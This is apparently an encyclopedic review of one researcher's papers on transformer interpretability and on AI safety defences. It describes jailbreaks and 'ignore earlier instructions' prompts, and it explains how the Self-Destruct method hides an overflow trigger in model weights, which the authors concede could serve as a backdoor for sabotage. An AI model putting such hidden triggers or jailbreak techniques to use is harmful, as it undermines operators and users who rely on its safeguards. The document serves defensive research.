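If Reversed Attention shows how a head's scores should change, it should be possible to change them directly, without training. Katz and Wolf call this attention patching. They compute the Reversed Attention maps for a set of training examples and average them for each head. On a new prompt, they add each head's average map to its forward attention, multiplied by a scaling factor that must be negative under the sign convention above. Every Reversed Attention row sums to zero, so the patched row still sums to one.

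Patching raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on antonyms from 0.18 to 0.56 when the prompt contained one example. As a control, Katz and Wolf added averaged forward attention instead, and accuracy reached 0.43, so much of this gain does not depend on the backward pass. The gap between patching and the control was larger in Meta's OPT-1.3B, where patching raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.57 and the control reached only 0.26. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL never capitalised a word correctly. Patching raised its accuracy to 0.94, while the control left it at zero. Patching helped much less when the prompt contained ten examples, for instance raising accuracy on antonyms from 0.57 to 0.62.

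Patching is an intervention, so these results are stronger evidence for this interpretation of the maps than the tomato example is. But the method adds one fixed map to each head, so all prompts must have the same length and format. This makes some tasks easy. In "choose the middle word of three", the answer is in nearly the same place every time, so a fixed map can direct attention there. GPT-2 XL reached 100% on this task even without examples.

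Katz and Wolf describe both experiments as a proof of concept on simple tasks, and report that full gradient descent does better than patching. Their derivation leaves out rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use to encode the order of tokens, but they ran the head-ranking test on two models that use these embeddings, Llama 2 7B and GPT-J.

### Segment-based attention masking

In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) changed which tokens a model can attend to, whereas attention patching adjusts existing attention scores. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025.

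GPT-style models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This is unavoidable while a model generates text, because later tokens do not exist yet, but a prompt is complete before the model starts. If a question comes after a long passage, the mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes the passage.

Katz and colleagues divide a chat prompt into segments, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message. Tokens in the same segment can attend to one another in both directions. With $i$ as the current token, $j$ as the token it might attend to and $S$ as the segment number, the mask is

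$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ or } S(i) = S(j) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model adds $M$ to the scores before the softmax, so entries of $-\infty$ become attention scores of zero. Generated tokens do not share a segment, so the model still generates its answer under the causal mask. Because the system prompt cannot attend to the user's message, an operator can process a fixed system prompt once and reuse the result for every user.

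Earlier models with a similar mask needed training from scratch. Katz and colleagues instead fine-tuned seven existing models on 170,000 reasoning questions, once with each mask. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen weight matrices, here those for queries and values. The test covered eight multiple-choice benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, including HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a short description. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

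| Model | Average, causal mask | Average, segment mask | HellaSwag, causal mask | HellaSwag, segment mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.0 | 82.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.0 | 85.8 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.1 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 | 88.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |

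The average rose for every model, even though Katz and colleagues had chosen the learning rates that worked best with the causal mask. Four of the seven models got worse on HellaSwag, which has longer prompts than the other tasks. Katz and colleagues suspect that they truncated too many of these prompts during fine-tuning.

Half of the largest gain in the table, 6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, comes from HellaSwag, where the model scored only 66.7% with the causal mask. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, scored 90.7%, so the Qwen baseline may have trained badly, which would inflate the gain. For Llama-3.2-1B, the gain depends on which weights the researchers trained. When they included the key matrix and two MLP matrices, its average gain shrank from 5.3 points to 1.7, and its HellaSwag score fell from 65.7% to 62.4%.

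A model cannot use the new mask without fine-tuning. When Katz and colleagues trained with the causal mask and tested with the segment mask, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.5% and the 1B version scored zero. Training with the segment mask and testing with the causal mask did less damage, with averages of 64.4% for the 3B model and 35.1% for the 1B. Adaptation takes fairly little compute. The 3B model took about 90 minutes to train for 10,000 steps on a single graphics card, although the main runs lasted 63,000 steps.

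In the attention maps of the fine-tuned 1B model, some heads kept their old patterns while others began to attend to later tokens. One head in layer 10 attends almost exclusively to the next token, up to the end of each segment. The experiments do not cover long generated answers, and all the models were base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions.

### TensorLens

A single attention map describes one head in one layer and leaves out the MLP layers. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman, Katz and Wolf, 2026) represents an entire transformer as one linear operator for a given input.

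Most of a transformer's non-linear parts only set numbers by which the model multiplies its vectors. Atad and colleagues run the model on one input and hold these numbers fixed, so that every remaining step is linear. The fixed numbers are the attention scores, the factor by which layer norm rescales each hidden state, and the ratio of each MLP activation to its value before the non-linear function.

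In the basic version, a block applies attention, adds the result to its input, and applies a layer norm. It then applies the MLP layer, adds the result to that layer's input, and applies a second layer norm. The block's operator is the product of these steps, and the model's operator is the product of its blocks' operators. Atad and colleagues change the order for models such as GPT-2, which apply layer norm before each layer.

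A token-by-token matrix cannot represent what MLP layers do within each hidden state, so the operator is a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. For $n$ tokens and hidden states of length $d$, its size is $n \times d \times n \times d$. Each entry links one entry of an input vector to one entry of an output vector. To get a readable map, Atad and colleagues reduce the $d \times d$ table for each pair of tokens to a single number, either the table's norm or its contribution to the actual output.

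They tested the maps by masking the input tokens that each map ranked as most important and measuring how far the final hidden state moved. The better the map, the further the state should move. On DeiT-Base, an image model, the two versions of TensorLens scored 0.82 and 0.66, while methods that average or multiply attention maps across layers scored below 0.6. On BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, the two versions scored 0.158 and 0.101, while the other methods scored below 0.09.

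The advantage mostly disappeared in next-token prediction, the setting of Katz's earlier papers. On Pythia-1B, TensorLens tied with an average of attention maps that included values, residual connections and layer norm. On Phi-1.5, that average scored 0.934 and a simpler one scored 0.905, both higher than TensorLens's best score of 0.892. Atad and colleagues call these results less conclusive. They suggest that models trained to predict the next token rely mainly on nearby tokens, which makes the test less informative.

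They also tested the operator on relations between words, such as from "teacher" to "school". They averaged the operators from three examples of a relation and applied the average to new words. On Pythia-1B, this reproduced the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method on most relations. However, the earlier method was designed for hidden states inside the model, and Atad and colleagues applied it to the input embeddings to match their set-up. On some relations, including the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to chance.

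Once bias terms are included, the operator exactly reproduces the model's output for the input it came from. It is less clear how well the operator predicts the effect of changing that input, because the attention scores and other numbers it holds fixed would change too. Atad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, but one of its two terms is the size of the change in the model's output, so the limit does not show that the operator follows that change. They also acknowledge choosing some steps for simplicity, including the ratio used for MLP activations.

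For 128 tokens in GPT-2 medium, the full tensor would have about 17 billion entries, nearly 50 times as many as the model has weights. Atad and colleagues save memory by computing only the part for one output token. Even so, they limited their experiments to models of around a billion weights and inputs of moderate length.

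## Safety methods and stated views on safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get past the refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Katz has co-authored two defences against jailbreaks, AlignTree and Self-Destruct, as well as ERASE, a method for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model.

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2025) developed AlignTree, which blocks a prompt if the model's hidden states resemble those that harmful prompts produce. They subtracted the model's average hidden state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction", then measured how far the last token's hidden state points along it in each layer. Small non-linear classifiers supply further scores from hidden states at the start and end of the prompt, and 50 shallow decision trees combine all the scores. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlignTree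 cut the success rate of malware requests from 91% to 4% without blocking any harmless test questions. A classifier that used only the refusal direction left the rate at 89%. For prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, AlignTree cut the success rate only from 50% to 41%.

### How Self-Destruct works

AlignTree runs a separate classifier alongside the model. In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) instead build the safeguard into the model's own weights, so that the calculation fails if the prompt is harmful.

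The failure depends on how computers store numbers. BF16, the default format of the models in the paper, uses 16 bits per number, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. It keeps only two or three significant digits but can represent values up to about 3.39 × 10³⁸. Any larger result overflows and becomes infinity. Further arithmetic with infinity soon produces NaN ("not a number"), for instance when the softmax subtracts infinity from infinity. The NaN values spread through the remaining blocks to the logits, so the program has no valid probabilities for picking the next token and stops with an error.

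Self-Destruct causes an overflow where one attention head multiplies queries by keys. Katz and colleagues first run the model on 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts and record the hidden states that enter the head's layer. They stack the harmless ones in a matrix $H$. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into perpendicular directions ordered by size, then gives them a set of directions $V_0$ in which the harmless hidden states have almost no component:

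$$H V_0 \approx 0$$

Within $V_0$, they look for the directions in which the harmful hidden states are largest. Harmful prompts vary a lot, so they sort them into groups and take directions from each group. Eight groups with one direction each worked well on all the models. They collect these directions in a matrix $M$, repeat its columns until it is as wide as the head, and multiply it by a very large number $D$, the "destruction factor". Finally, they add the result to the head's query and key weights:

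$$W_q' = W_q + D\,M \qquad\qquad W_k' = W_k + D\,M$$

The product $hM$ should be close to zero for a harmless hidden state $h$, so the query and key should barely change, but for a harmful one both become very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, $D$ is 10¹⁸ and the head has 64 entries, so each of the eight directions appears eight times. If a harmful hidden state has a component of 10 along one of them, eight entries of the query and eight of the key are about 10¹⁹. Each pair multiplies to about 10³⁸, and the eight products add up to about 8 × 10³⁸, which is too large for BF16. With a component of 5, the sum would be about 2 × 10³⁸, which fits.

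The separation between harmless and harmful prompts cannot be perfect. Hidden states from 500 prompts span at most 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B, so a new harmless prompt may well have some component in $V_0$. Even a component of one billionth would add about 10⁹ to the query and key, far more than their usual size. The altered head therefore probably behaves abnormally on many ordinary prompts, and the model still works because it has hundreds of other heads. Katz and colleagues argue that the softmax limits the effect of moderate increases, but they do not examine what the head does on harmless prompts.

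They choose the layer, the head and $D$ by testing different combinations. For each one, they take the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model blocks and subtract the share of 100 harmless prompts that it blocks. They keep the combination with the largest difference. If $D$ is too large, the trap blocks harmless prompts, and if it is too small, the trap lets harmful ones through. The choice of layer matters more than the choice of head. Every model reached a difference above 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but they measured this on the same prompts they used to choose the settings.

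### Tests on ten models

Katz and colleagues then tested ten models from five families on other data. Four sets of 100 harmful prompts covered malware requests, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, and two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak. Four sets of 100 harmless questions tested everyday reasoning and science. They compared their method with other defences, including a gibberish filter, asking the same model to judge the prompt or the answer, and running several slightly altered copies of the prompt. They did not compare it with defences that use a second model as a guard.

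The table averages the paper's results over the four sets of each kind. Attack success is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unprotected model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, best rival | Attack success, Self-Destruct | Harmless questions blocked by Self-Destruct (%) | Change in accuracy |
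|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 13.3 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 | −1.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 20.8 | +3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 22.3 | 2.0 | 7.5 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 12.8 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
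| Gemma-2-2B | 14.5 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

Self-Destruct had the lowest attack success on seven models and tied with a rival method on Gemma-2-9B, where the rival blocked far more harmless questions (17.5%). Katz and colleagues state that it did best on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, but in their results a rival also did better on Falcon3-7B. Some figures in the appendix are inconsistent. For example, the text gives 34% for prompts telling the protected Falcon3-7B to ignore its instructions, while the table gives 7%.

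False alarms are a bigger problem, although Katz and colleagues describe the trap as "leaving normal functionality unaffected". With the trap, Qwen2.5-7B blocked 22% of questions about social situations and Llama-3.2-3B blocked 36% of questions about everyday physics. The unprotected models refused fewer than 3% of harmless questions on average.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret for some models. Falcon3-7B's score on science questions rose from 42% to 86% with the safeguard, although a safeguard cannot add scientific knowledge. The unprotected Llama-3.2-3B scored 1% on a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. The scoring probably depended on the format of the answers as well as their content.

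Katz and colleagues also tried using the trap to fingerprint a model. They calibrated it on harmless sentences with and without a secret passcode, so that an owner could identify a copy of the model by making the copy fail. The difference score was 0.95 or higher on both models they tested, even with random passcodes.

For social bias, they targeted questions from BBQ, a benchmark of bias in question answering. The trap blocked all the BBQ questions in the test and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They call this "complete suppression of biased responses", but BBQ questions also have unbiased correct answers, which the trap blocked too. It may have detected the benchmark's distinctive format rather than bias.

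### A crash instead of a refusal

A model refuses a request by generating text, and a jailbreak works by making other text more likely. Self-Destruct usually stops the model at the first token, so there is no answer for the jailbreak to influence. The weights don't change, and the model can process the next prompt normally.

A model that refuses a request can explain why and offer safer help, but a numerical error looks like a fault. If a harmless question triggered the error, the user would not know why unless the operator's software caught it and displayed a message. Katz and colleagues tested one prompt at a time, but on a server that processes several at once, a crash could also interrupt other people's requests.

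The result of an overflow also depends on the software. In PyTorch, a common framework for running models, the error appears when the program samples the next token at random. If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, as in the experiments, the model instead repeats a single token, which for Llama 3 is an exclamation mark.

When Katz and colleagues tried to fine-tune models protected by the trap, every attempt failed at the first step with NaN gradients, even on harmless data. They attribute this to the trap's huge weights, which the backward pass also multiplies by. This side effect prevents anyone from removing the safeguard by ordinary fine-tuning, but it also prevents legitimate users from adapting the model. Gradient-based jailbreak methods failed for the same reason, and prompts that one such method had found on an unprotected copy did not work on the protected model.

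This resistance has limited practical use. Fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks require access to the weights, and Katz and colleagues concede that anyone who has the weights and knows about the trap can easily find and remove it. If a company keeps the weights private, attackers can still send the protected model many prompts and learn from its responses. The paper does not test such attacks, because its automatically generated jailbreaks came from attacks on other models.

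Katz and colleagues did not test quantised models, which store weights in smaller formats to save memory. They write in their limitations section that they did not evaluate the method across platforms, but they report in an appendix that traps calibrated on Nvidia chips also worked on Apple's. They acknowledge that users may regard a hidden trigger as a backdoor, and that others could use the same technique for sabotage or manipulation.

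### ERASE

Self-Destruct leaves harmful knowledge in the model and blocks its use, whereas unlearning aims to remove the knowledge. A simple approach to unlearning is to train the model to do worse on the examples it should forget, but this often damages other abilities because the updates change the weights regardless of what else depends on them. ERASE, which Waizman, Katz and Wolf presented in Findings of EMNLP 2026, addresses this damage in three ways, according to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Shahar Katz* page.

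The first is a filter that weakens the gradient along the main directions that the retained knowledge uses. If an update has a component of 3 along one of these directions and 2 along a direction that the retained knowledge hardly uses, a filter that cuts the first component to a tenth would leave 0.3 and 2. Most of the remaining change would then do little harm to the retained knowledge. Self-Destruct similarly places its trap in directions that harmless prompts barely use.

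ERASE also calculates the error only at meaningful tokens, such as the name of the city in a sentence about where someone was born. Raising the error on other words, such as "in", could damage the model's general use of language.

The third part is a target for the error on each example. This error, $-\log p$ as in *Backward Lens*, has no upper limit, so a method that keeps raising it can damage the model long after the fact is gone. ERASE stops training on an example once its error reaches the target. A target of 3, for instance, would mean the correct token has a probability of about 5%. ERASE needs no reference model, and its training loss includes no examples of knowledge to keep.

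Waizman, Katz and Wolf tested ERASE on TOFU and MUSE, which *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes as standard benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them. MUSE-News uses news articles and checks, among other things, whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it still knows the facts, and whether an outsider could tell that the articles were in its training data.

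ERASE had the highest overall score on TOFU across four model families and two sizes of forget set, with the best privacy and nearly the original level of general ability. On MUSE-News, it was best at both forgetting and retaining, and its privacy score was closest to that of a model retrained without the articles. The abstract ranks the methods but doesn't give their scores, so the size of ERASE's lead is unclear.

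It also does not report whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, which likewise keeps updates away from widely used representations, measures how much dangerous knowledge a model shows after an attack meant to restore it. Doing well on TOFU is weaker evidence for safety, because the model learns TOFU's invented facts in a brief extra round of training, while dangerous knowledge usually comes from the original training data.

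The ERASE abstract does not mention Katz's earlier analysis of gradients in *Backward Lens*. It uses the term "error-signal", and *Backward Lens* showed how each token contributes to a gradient, but these similarities don't show that ERASE builds on that work.

### Stated views and funding

Katz's published statements on safety come from joint papers, so they may not reflect Katz's views alone. In the Self-Destruct paper, Katz and colleagues call misuse and misalignment "a central safety concern". They describe interpretability methods, Katz's speciality, as "limited in scope and maturity" and present Self-Destruct as a complement to other defences. The ethics statements in *Backward Lens* and *Reversed Attention* express hope that such research will lead to safer and "more aligned" models. In the AlignTree paper, Goren and colleagues call for more efficient defences. Neither the AlignTree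 nor the Self-Destruct paper takes a position on when advanced AI will arrive, how governments should regulate it or whether it could cause a catastrophe.

Katz's early papers acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but this is not evidence of Katz's own views on safety. The funders of AlignTree and Self-Destruct include Tel Aviv University's Center for AI and Data Science; Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology; and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, which supports research on Parkinson's disease.
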